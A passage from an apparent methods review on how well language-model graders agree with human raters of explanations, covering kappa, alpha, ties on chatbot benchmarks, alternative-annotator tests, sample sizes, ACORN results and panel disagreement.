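Alpha is a little lower than weighted kappa for the harsh grader. Kappa corrects for chance using each rater's own label frequencies, while alpha pools all the ratings and so counts a difference in severity as disagreement.

With yes/no labels, Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. For the grader that catches four of the seven unrelated explanations, it is 0.54, the same as kappa, because the grader and the people answer "no" equally often. The correlations that Brassard and colleagues report for yes/no criteria can be read the same way.

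Each of these measures covers one criterion at a time, so none shows a halo effect directly. A team can look for one by checking whether the criteria correlate more strongly with each other in the grader's labels than in the human labels.

### Kappa and ties on chatbot benchmarks

The largest study to compare raw agreement with kappa covers chatbot answers rather than explanations. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as graders and collected about 541,000 judgments. The models chose between two answers, with built-in reasoning turned off or minimized where possible.

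| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label means | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Experts preferred this answer, or called a tie | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | This answer is correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | This is the benchmark's chosen answer | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, every grader's raw agreement with human ratings was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, and warn that a grader with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

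Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large. Norman and colleagues put it at about one third on MT-Bench, because the three labels (first answer, second answer and tie) are roughly balanced. At that rate, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would mean raw agreement of about 65%.

Ties are the more likely cause. The raw agreement figures leave out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people call 100 of 300 comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly between first and second answers. If a grader never calls a tie but picks the same winner as people in 170 of the other 200 comparisons, its agreement without ties is 85%. Over all 300 comparisons, its agreement is 57% and its kappa is 0.35.

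Two other figures support this reading. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) kept the ties in a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label on 68% of the sample, compared with the 83% that Norman and colleagues report for the same model without ties. On RewardBench, the human labels include no ties, so chance agreement is about one half. The graders' average raw agreement of 91% should therefore be about 9 points above kappa, close to the reported gap of 10.

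Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. Chance agreement is 50% for two balanced labels, but 87% when both raters answer "yes" 93% of the time, as in the ACORN example. Norman and colleagues' advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, provided it covers the same items as the raw figure.

A kappa of 0.45 may also be less bad than it looks. The experts in Calderon and colleagues' sample agreed with each other on 66% of the comparisons. Their Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, was 0.49, and the 21 graders' kappas are similar. The samples and calculations differ, but the graders seem to have agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

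The graders' rankings by kappa changed a lot between benchmarks. Eleven of the 21 moved by at least four places, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of this is noise, since the sampling error of a kappa on MT-Bench is roughly ±0.03 and neighbouring graders there are less than 0.01 apart on average. But noise can't explain Llama's fall, because its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28 and the best grader's was 0.88. On MT-Bench a grader has to pick the answer people prefer, while on JudgeBench it has to pick the correct one, often in mathematics or code, so it can do well on one and badly on the other.

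*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found similar variation. Reliability depended on the property being rated, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text. A good result on a chatbot benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade commonsense explanations.

### Is the grader as good as one more person?

A kappa or correlation is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would score, since even a very good rater would fall short of 1. Several tests therefore compare the grader with individual people.

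The simplest check is the replace-one-rater method, which Brassard and colleagues used for ACORN. They calculated alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, for the five human raters, then replaced a randomly chosen rater's label with the grader's and calculated it again. They repeated this twenty times and averaged the results. If alpha falls, the grader agrees with people less than they agree with each other. If it stays the same, the grader agrees with them about as much as they agree with each other. If it rises, the grader agrees with the majority more often than a typical rater does. With the stronger graders, alpha stayed the same or rose on most criteria.

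The method is not very sensitive, because the grader belongs to only four of the ten pairs among five raters. If the grader's agreement with each person on the star ratings were only 0.51, compared with ACORN's human alpha of 0.61, the mixed group's alpha would still be about 0.57. The method also has no threshold for how large a drop in alpha is acceptable.

The *alternative annotator test* by Calderon and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and works as follows.

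1. Leave out one rater, C, and measure how close C's rating of each explanation is to the remaining raters' ratings. Do the same for the grader.
2. Count how often the grader is at least as close as C, and how often C is at least as close as the grader. A draw counts for both.
3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than C's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a grader is cheaper than a person.
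4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that raters A, B and C give the mosquito explanation 5, 5 and 4 stars, and the grader gives it 5. When C is left out, the grader wins because its rating matches A's and B's, while C's is one star lower. When A is left out, the grader and A draw because they gave the same rating.

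Suppose that over 100 explanations the grader is closer to the others than C is on 25, C is closer on 20, and they tie on 55. The grader is then at least as close as C on 80% of them, and C is at least as close as the grader on 75%. A five-point lead could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.23). With ε = 0.1, however, the test is only whether the grader is less than ten points behind C, so the p-value drops to about 0.01 and the grader wins against C, subject to the correction in step 4.

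The allowance, ε, therefore matters a great deal. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. These values make sense on cost grounds, but they make the test most lenient where the human ratings are likely to be best. A team that cares more about accuracy than cost could set ε to zero, though it would then need more data.

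Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On a dataset of rated summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. Each criterion for explanations therefore needs its own test, because a model that passes on "contrastive" may still fail on "factual".

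The test tracks each rater across many items, which is a problem when every crowdworker rates only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning the replace-one-rater method into a formal test that doesn't require records of who gave which rating. The program draws a random sample of the explanations with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It picks three human ratings for each, calculates alpha, replaces one of the three with the grader's rating and calculates alpha again. It repeats these steps several hundred times. The grader passes if the change in alpha, plus a margin, is positive in at least 95% of the repetitions.

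By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement. With a human alpha of 0.61, the disagreement is 0.39 and the margin is 0.039, so the mixed group's alpha must stay above about 0.57. The grader belongs to two of the three pairs in each group, so its agreement with the human raters can be up to about 0.06 lower than their agreement with one another.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. In one image dataset that also has known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

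The margin grows as human agreement falls, so the test becomes too easy when the raters hardly agree. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that the test can't detect errors that the grader shares with the raters. If both accept a common myth as a fact, their agreement on "factual" will be high.

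The third test, in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), covers general answer comparison. In it, 54 models and three experts scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. The first step removed every model whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36 models. Han and colleagues added a second step because correlation doesn't show whether a grader is consistently too harsh. They give the hypothetical example of a grader that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa, a measure of agreement, is only 0.45.

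The second step calculates the grader's average kappa with the three experts and expresses it as a z-score:

z = (κ_grader − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the experts. Han and colleagues call a grader "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They classed 23 models as human-like and four as super-consistent.

The z-score is a shaky version of an attractive idea, which is to measure a grader against the normal spread between people. Three experts form only three pairs, so σ is the spread of three numbers, and the z-score ignores the sampling error in the grader's own kappa. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The printed formula uses only the experts' kappas, which would give every grader the same baseline, but the paper's appendix describes a baseline that changes with the grader. One model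 with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04, almost exactly the human average, although the experts' average kappa was 0.801. Another passed with a kappa of 0.753 while a third failed with 0.754, so the kappas themselves are more informative than the categories.

### How many explanations and raters are enough?

Teams often check a grader on only 30 to 60 explanations. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for three typical results at different sample sizes. The kappa column assumes two balanced labels.

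| Explanations | Raw agreement of 80% | Kappa of 0.60 | Rank correlation of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63–90% | 0.31–0.89 | 0.45–0.85 |
| 60 | 68–88% | 0.40–0.80 | 0.54–0.81 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 0.44–0.76 | 0.58–0.79 |
| 300 | 75–84% | 0.51–0.69 | 0.64–0.76 |

With 30 explanations, a kappa of 0.60 is compatible with a mediocre grader and with an excellent one. Sixty are enough to expose a grader that is close to guessing, but not to choose between two graders with kappas of 0.55 and 0.65. For the raw agreement column, a simple formula gives nearly the same intervals in larger samples:

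p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the raw agreement and n is the number of explanations. For other measures, a team can use the bootstrap, the resampling method behind AltRA-Test. The team draws 60 explanations with replacement from its original 60, recalculates the measure, and repeats this at least a thousand times. It then takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. If several explanations answer the same question, the team should resample whole questions, because such explanations tend to succeed or fail together.

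The formal tests need somewhat more data. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, but in their experiments the stricter allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150 items. Omar and colleagues arrive at about 100 items with three ratings each. In their simulations, with 100 items the test accepted 88% of the graders that were better than the human raters, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse graders. Yes/no labels need more items than scales with several steps, which matters for ACORN's criteria.

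At ACORN's rate of pay, three human ratings for each of 100 explanations cost $75 and take less than four hours of work, not counting recruitment. A developer who plans to grade thousands of explanations with a model therefore has little reason to have people rate only 30.

Rare labels are harder to check because a random sample contains few of them. In a random sample of 60 explanations with ACORN's label frequencies, only about four are unrelated to their question, and a sample of 30 has an 11% chance of containing none. Even a grader that caught all four might catch only half of such explanations in the long run. Getting 30 unrelated explanations by random sampling would take about 430 ratings per rater. Adding unrelated explanations on purpose takes fewer ratings, and the team can then report how many of them the grader catches and how many related ones it wrongly rejects. Raw agreement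 and kappa from such a sample don't apply to the original mix, but the team can recalculate both from the two error rates and the true label frequencies.

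## How closely do the grades match human ratings of explanations?

The main evidence on commonsense explanations comes from ACORN, a dataset in which five people rated each explanation. Brassard and colleagues used it to test whether a language model could replace one of the five raters, or all of them. They tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

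The first test used the replace-one-rater method and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The second measured Spearman's rank correlation between the grader's labels and the majority labels. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the approximate correlation a grader would get if it gave every explanation the average rating of its set. These figures are calculated from the published averages for ACORN's eight sets of explanations.

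| Criterion | Alpha, five people | Alpha, four people and GPT-4o | GPT-4o's correlation | Best correlation of 13 models | Correlation from the set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | – |
| Overall | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Well-written | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Related | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Factual | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
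| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.570 | 0.587 | 0.715 | – | – |

### One rater among five

Mean alpha was 0.587 when GPT-4o was one of the five raters and 0.570 when all the raters were human. Including GPT-4o raised alpha on six criteria and lowered it slightly on two.

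Only four of the ten pairs of raters include GPT-4o, so its average agreement with one person, x, follows roughly from

0.6 × 0.570 + 0.4 × x = 0.587

which gives x ≈ 0.61. Two people agreed with each other at 0.57. The same sum for single criteria gives GPT-4o a clear lead on whether an explanation is well written (0.48 against 0.37) and a small deficit on unnecessary information (0.39 against 0.43).

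GPT-4o can have a higher agreement score than the people it replaced without being a better judge, because a grader of average severity tends to be closer to the other raters. If three people give an explanation two, three and four stars, for example, the middle rating is one star from each of the others, which are two stars apart. ACORN's 28 raters differed in severity by more than a star.

Because the method is not very sensitive, even weak graders did not score very low. The lowest mean alpha of any model was 0.539, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.49 with one person.

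### A substitute for all five

The correlations with the majority labels vary far more. Among the four main models, the highest correlation per criterion ranged from 0.54 for unnecessary information to 0.93 for contrast, both from the open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 and GPT-4, which is a year older, averaged 0.722, a difference too small to matter.

For a yes/no criterion, a correlation translates into errors fairly directly. People found unnecessary information in about 17% of the explanations. If GPT-4o flagged the same number, its correlation of 0.46 means that it would find about 55% of the ones people flagged, and that 45% of its own flags would be false alarms. For contrast, it would find 94%. (The figure for "supports" is harder to read, because a rank correlation treats the answer letters as if they were numbers, so that mistaking (a) for (e) costs more than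 mistaking (a) for (b).)

People also fall short of a perfect score on this measure. The combined vote of three of the five raters had a correlation of 0.89 with the majority labels, even though their own votes counted towards those labels.

Some of the correlations look less impressive when compared with the last column of the table. ACORN mixes very good and very bad sources. The average overall rating is 1.89 stars in one set and 4.32 in another, so a grader can get a high correlation by telling the sets apart, even if it is poor at ranking the explanations within a set. Contrast is the most extreme case, because almost no explanation discusses the other answer in five of the sets, while about 95% do in the remaining three. Knowing only which set an explanation came from is enough to get a correlation of 0.95, as high as the best model's.

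GPT-4o scored far above the imaginary grader on relatedness and factual correctness, so it must have judged individual explanations. It was hardly any better than the imaginary grader on good writing and unnecessary information. But a real grader isn't told which set an explanation comes from, so it has to do some reading to score even that well.

This matters to a developer comparing two versions of one model, because their explanations will resemble each other much more than ACORN's sets do. If GPT-4o gave each of the eight sets the same average rating as people did, and its ratings varied as much as theirs, its correlation of 0.76 with people's star ratings would fall to about 0.54 within a set. Chiang and Lee had found the same pattern with short stories.

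Unnecessary information also stands out because larger models were not reliably better at grading it. The correlation with human ratings was 0.47 for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, 0.31 for the middle one and 0.35 for the largest. It fell from 0.39 to 0.19 between the smaller and larger versions of Google's Gemma 2, but rose from 0.31 to 0.54 between those of Mixtral. On most other criteria, the larger versions of Llama were clearly ahead. Perhaps the models applied a different standard from the raters for what counts as unnecessary, which more capability would not fix.

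Brassard and colleagues recommend against replacing human raters completely. They suggest using graders during development or for filtering, and people for the final evaluation. In her thesis, Brassard is slightly more positive and calls the same results promising, provided that users measure a grader's biases and account for them. Both views fit the data, because a correlation of 0.76 is high enough for filtering out the worst explanations but too low for deciding whether a model's average rating has improved by a tenth of a star.

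SemEval-2026 Task 5 is a more recent test of everyday judgment, on word meanings in short stories. Wu and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.717 on it with GPT-5.2. That is lower than GPT-4o's 0.76 on ACORN's star ratings, but the two aren't directly comparable because the stories revolve around ambiguous words, while ACORN contains many clearly bad explanations.

### Explanations in other fields

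Five studies from 2025 and 2026, most using newer models, compared graders with people on other kinds of explanation. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, looked at explanations of how an event should change a forecast. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had AI agents explain what the parts of small neural networks do. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, studied explanations of software failures, and Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, studied explanations of film recommendations. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, studied passages meant to justify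 a predicted ruling in human-rights cases, which were extracted from the case documents rather than written as free-text explanations.

| Study | Sample | Criterion | Among people | Graders and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues | 60 explanations, five raters each | Contains the key points | Fleiss's κ 0.50 | κ 0.81–0.84 with the majority |
| Khan and colleagues | 110 descriptions, two raters | Describes the part correctly | κ 0.80 | κ 0.75 |
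| | 62 summaries, two raters | Identifies the network's task | κ 0.96 | κ 0.86 |
| | 110 test plans, two raters | Would test the hypothesis | κ 0.46 | κ 0.48 |
| Porbeck and colleagues | 24 explanations, 12 raters | Identifies the problem | Unanimous on 42% | 86% raw agreement |
| | | Explains the cause clearly | Unanimous on 17% | 74% |
| | | Suggests useful next steps | Unanimous on 38% | 88% |
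| | | Is brief | Unanimous on 0% | 58% |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | 100 explanations, about 17 raters each | Six ratings, such as satisfaction | α 0.04–0.11 | α 0.45 for the best grader |
| Namazov and colleagues | 30 sets of passages, one expert | Passages suffice for the ruling | – | κ −0.03 to 0.40 |
| | | Passages support the ruling | – | κ −0.23 to 0.29 |

The highest kappas come from tasks in which the graders had a reference answer. In one practice item from the forecasting study, a restaurant expects three times its usual orders from 17:00 to 23:00 on Valentine's Day. The reference explanation gives the threefold increase, the date and the hours, so the grader has to find a few definite points in a short text. An explanation that triples the orders for those hours passes, and one that predicts a closed restaurant fails.

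GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched the majority label on 92% or 93% of the 60 forecast explanations. They did at least as well as the average rater, who agreed 88% of the time with a majority that included the rater's own vote. The kappas in the table (0.81 and above for the graders, against 0.50 among people) don't show that the graders were far better than the raters, because the graders were compared with a majority of five, which is more stable than the one other person each rater was compared with. The sample is also small. Ashok and colleagues give an interval of 0.71 to 0.91 for a kappa of 0.81, but the usual formula gives something closer to 0.65 to 0.97.

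The neural-network study is a harder case because its explanations are technical and can be partly right. One of its networks reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An early part of the network detects each "x", and a later part averages the results. An agent correctly described the later part as computing the running fraction, but added that it attends more to positions containing an "x". That part actually attends to all earlier positions equally, so the description counted as partly correct.

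Two graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored these descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. They did the same with their two human raters. The graders' combined scores agreed well with the humans', with a kappa of 0.75 on the descriptions and 0.86 on the summaries of the network's task. Single graders agreed a little less well with individual people, and a user who runs only one grader should expect similar figures. On a smaller set of 68 descriptions, the kappa between one grader and one person was between 0.63 and 0.78, compared with 0.83 between the two people. On the summaries, it was 0.73 or 0.74, compared with 0.96 between the two people.

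The graders had much more trouble with the agents' plans for testing their own hypotheses. A sound plan describes an experiment whose result would support or refute the hypothesis, and there was no reference plan to compare it with. The kappa was 0.48, but the two people reached only 0.46 with each other. Khan and colleagues therefore dropped soundness from their official scores. Averages over many items can still be useful when the individual grades are not. Graders and people ranked the four agents in the same order by average soundness, with GPT-5.4 first and the small model Qwen3-Coder last, although the graders' averages cover all the plans and the people's only a sample.

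### A sample without bad explanations

Once we account for how often people passed the explanations, the results don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that graders are a reliable stand-in for people on the causal and practical criteria, and less so on brevity. Their raw agreement figures only seem to support it, at 74% to 88% on the first three criteria and 58% on the last.

People passed 91% of the explanations for identifying the problem, 78% for clarity, 90% for useful next steps and 58% for brevity. A program that passed every explanation would have agreed with them at these same rates, which are higher than the three graders' average agreement on every criterion. One of the graders, Grok 4.1 Fast, passed every explanation for useful next steps and so had the highest agreement on that criterion. After correcting for chance, agreement (kappa) was between −0.02 and 0.16 for all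 combinations of grader and criterion.

The graders may not be as bad as that suggests, because the sample contained almost nothing for them to detect. On the first three criteria, the average share of votes for the more popular label was the same as the overall share of passes. This can only happen if each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half of its raters. Any fail on these criteria therefore went against the majority or matched half of a tied vote. All 24 explanations came from one model, which had been given all the available information about the bug.

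Brevity was the only criterion on which the majority of raters rejected any explanations. On that criterion, a grader that always matched the majority would have agreed with individual raters 67% of the time, while the actual graders agreed 58% of the time. The graders passed 90% of the explanations, compared with 58% for people, so they were too lenient about length. The study can't show how good the graders were on the other criteria.

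In a second, more varied part of the study, the same three models graded thousands of explanations written with different amounts of information, then used the explanations to try to fix the bugs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its explanations from three pieces of information, 89% of its fixes passed the test if the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% if it scored in the bottom quarter. The score combines the four grades with two automatic checks, and an easy bug may lead to both a good explanation and a good fix. Still, the gap of 55 percentage points makes it unlikely that the grades were just noise.

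The legal study has the opposite problem, since most of its material was bad. Two automatic methods picked out passages from ten cases, and many of these were fragments such as "non-enforcement (section 74)". A lawyer found that nine of the ten sets from one method, and seven of the ten from the other, neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. The remaining ten sets came from another lawyer, who chose whole paragraphs. The best kappa was only 0.40, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.71, even though whole paragraphs would seem easy to tell from fragments.

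The three graders in that study were open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, which partly explains the result. Adding four of the lawyer's assessments to the prompt as examples raised Gemma 2's kappa on sufficiency from −0.03 to 0.20 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.40 to 0.30. Neither change means much with only 30 items. Namazov and colleagues also compared the graders with only one lawyer, so some of the disagreement could come from that lawyer's particular standards.

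### Questions of taste

In the film study, people and graders rated statements such as "I am satisfied with the explanation" on a scale from 1 to 5. The 216 participants agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict, which isn't surprising, since one statement was about whether the explanation made them want to watch the film. The 14 graders were asked to imagine a Friday evening in front of the television, with three films they had supposedly watched before.

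The best grader, a version of Grok 4.1, agreed with human ratings at an alpha of 0.45, compared with at most 0.11 among the participants themselves. The grader's alpha is probably higher because it was compared with average ratings, in which the tastes of about 17 people largely cancel out.

Wardatzky and colleagues wanted to know whether graders could help a designer choose between types of explanation. People and graders both rated a one-sentence baseline lowest of the five types, at 3.12 and 2.61 respectively. The graders preferred explanations based on the user's viewing history, while people preferred a type in which the language model writing the explanation had no information about the user and made up a history or a favourite genre. But the top four types were within 0.14 points of each other in the human ratings and 0.11 in the graders', so their order hardly matters. A designer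 could have used the graders to rule out the baseline, but not to choose among the other four.

Of the six statements, graders and people disagreed most on whether the explanation would help the user notice wrong recommendations. People gave this statement their highest average rating, 3.78, and tended to agree with it whenever they liked the explanation in other ways. The graders rated it independently of the other statements, and their average was below 3 in the larger set of explanations they graded. People may have relied on their general impression of the explanation, a halo effect, in which case the graders arguably followed the question more closely.

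### Which criteria do graders handle well?

These results suggest that graders do well on criteria they can check and badly on brevity, sufficiency and soundness. The studies used different models, raters and statistics, so this pattern has to be tested within each study.

The rule holds up best in the neural network study, where graders did much better on descriptions and summaries than on the soundness of plans. The legal study provides no evidence for it. All three graders had a higher kappa on sufficiency than on support when the prompt had no examples, although the intervals are so wide that the order could be due to chance. The software study can't be used to test the rule because its checkable criteria had almost no failures.

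In ACORN, graders came closest to people in judging which answer an explanation supports and whether it discusses the other one, both of which a reader can settle from the text itself. The correlation was lower for factual correctness (0.69) than for the vague overall rating (0.76), even though factual correctness sounds like the easiest criterion to check. The human raters also disagreed about factual correctness, with an alpha of 0.40. Part of the difficulty may be that they first had to decide whether an explanation stated any general fact. The majority chose "not applicable" for 10% of the explanations and "no" for only 4%.

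Human agreement on a criterion is a better guide to how closely a grader will match human ratings than how easily the criterion can be checked. When ACORN's eight criteria are ranked by how well people agreed with each other and by GPT-4o's correlation with the majority, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.88. When people apply a criterion consistently, a grader can usually learn what they mean by it from the same instructions. A reference answer probably helps for the same reason, since it gives people and graders the same list of points to look for.

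Unnecessary information is the main exception. People agreed about it about as well as they did about new information (0.43 and 0.44), but GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was only 0.46 for unnecessary information, compared with 0.71 for new information. Together with the leniency about length in the software study, this suggests that graders are weak at judging what a text could do without, and that human disagreement doesn't explain the weakness. A team that cares about concise explanations should check this criterion separately, with enough padded examples to see whether the grader notices the padding.

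On soundness, the models grading the test plans agreed with people as well as the people agreed with each other, so there is no evidence that the models were less reliable than the human raters. A better model might not raise the kappa at all unless the raters first agreed on what makes a plan sound.

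## What is the right grade when people disagree?

The comparisons with human ratings so far have mostly treated the majority label as correct and any departure from it as the grader's error. This makes sense if the raters are judging the same thing and disagree only by mistake. If they have different standards, or if a question has several reasonable readings, a grader can be marked wrong for agreeing with a reasonable minority.

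### How ACORN's raters differed

ACORN's strictest rater gave 2.66 stars on average and its most lenient gave 3.72. Chance differences in which explanations they rated probably explain little of this gap. The 27 people in Brassard's analysis rated about 650 explanations each on average, and the mean of 650 randomly chosen ratings would typically be off by 0.05 stars. Brassard considers whether people who rated many explanations became lenient because strictness takes more effort. The correlation between how many explanations a person rated and their average rating was 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with 27 people, and some of the busiest raters were strict.

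A four-star rating means different things from different raters, since it is 1.34 above the strictest rater's average but only 0.28 above the most lenient rater's. A team can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average, if the raters saw comparable explanations. But severity is only part of the disagreement. Two people can reject the same share of explanations without rejecting the same ones, and agreement was low for both "well-written" (alpha = 0.37) and "factual" (alpha = 0.40).

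A single rater can change the majority label. Suppose five people give an explanation 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 stars, so the label is 4. If a stricter rater had replaced one of the two who gave 4 stars and had given 3, the label would be 3, while the average would only have fallen from 3.6 to 3.4. Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 get a label of 4 under ACORN's rule for ties, but would get a 2 if ties went to the lower rating.

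Averages are steadier, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

R₁ is the reliability of one person's ratings, and R_k is the reliability of the average of k people's ratings. If we use alpha as a rough estimate of R₁, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.89 for ACORN's overall stars and 0.75 for "well-written". We would expect these correlations between the average ratings of two separate panels of five from the same pool.

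Even a grader that exactly matched the average of a huge panel would correlate with the average of five people at only √R_k, or 0.86 for "well-written". Researchers sometimes correct for rater noise by dividing a grader's correlation by this ceiling. This would raise GPT-4o's 0.61 on "well-written" to about 0.71, which is approximate because the 0.61 is a correlation with majority labels. The correction assumes that the average opinion of a huge panel from the same pool is the right standard.

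### A reliable panel can be the wrong standard

The best test of that assumption uses news summaries rather than explanations. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries of 100 articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had followed the same instructions to rate every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Narayanan had one grader, Qwen2.5-32B, score the summaries, then compared its scores with the experts' average ratings and with the crowdworkers' average ratings.

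| Criterion | Grader and experts | Grader and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This grader would have seemed fairly good to a team with only the experts' ratings but worthless to one with only the crowdworkers' ratings. A stronger grader would not have resolved this difference. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

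Correcting for rater noise doesn't reveal the problem, because both panels were reliable. The reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.82 or 0.83 on every criterion for the crowdworkers, and between 0.71 and 0.96 for the experts. On coherence, the crowd panel's reliability caps a grader's correlation at 0.91, so the correction raises the grader's correlation only from 0.030 to 0.033. The correction accounts only for disagreement within a panel. If all five crowdworkers share a standard that has nothing to do with coherence, their agreement still counts as reliability.

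Narayanan also measured how much of the variance in ratings was explained by which system wrote the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is what chance alone would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore no use for ranking the systems, which was the purpose of the benchmark. Any team comparing models can run this check on its own human ratings before testing a grader against them.

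Narayanan rightly warns against concluding that experts are good raters and crowdworkers bad ones. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's ratings in the second. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49 in their only round, and rose to 0.71 in the second.

Narayanan looks for the cause of the split in how the ratings were commissioned but doesn't identify it. A clerical error could also explain the split. If someone had attached the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, but their ratings would match neither the experts nor the systems. Narayanan's checks compare agreement within each panel, so they wouldn't detect this error, and the ratings' high reliability didn't reveal the cause, whatever it was.

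Few datasets allow a comparison between two panels that rated the same texts. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed the whole check on individual texts. Most of the others lacked two identifiable panels that had rated the same texts. Two had such panels but contained responses from only one system, so they couldn't show whether the ratings distinguish between systems. ACORN has only one panel, so it can't show how another group, such as teachers, would have rated the same explanations.

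### Why commonsense has no single answer key

A belief is common sense partly because many people hold it, so a panel's judgment is harder to overrule than in arithmetic, where a proof can show that the panel is wrong. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) measured how widely people hold such beliefs by analysing the answers of 2,046 people to 4,407 statements, with about 23 people per statement. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would.

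Some statements got nearly unanimous answers. For example, 89% of people agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and all of them expected most others to agree. But people split 12 to 9 on "Eighty percent of success is showing up."

Nguyen and colleagues gave each statement a score that combines consensus with awareness of that consensus. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected most others to agree. Consensus runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, so here it is 2 × 19/22 − 1 = 0.73. Awareness is the share of people who predicted the majority view correctly, or 21/22 = 0.95. The score is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83.

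When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants into random halves and scored the statements separately in each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. They interpret this as evidence that people's commonsense beliefs vary a great deal. But each half contained only 11 or 12 people per statement, so much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation could be sampling error. The scores from the full sample would have a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

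The statements that divided people are better evidence, though many are opinions or aphorisms. Statements of fact scored about nine points higher on a 100-point scale. The mosquito item depends on facts about where insects live, so people should disagree about it less than about questions of feelings and motives.

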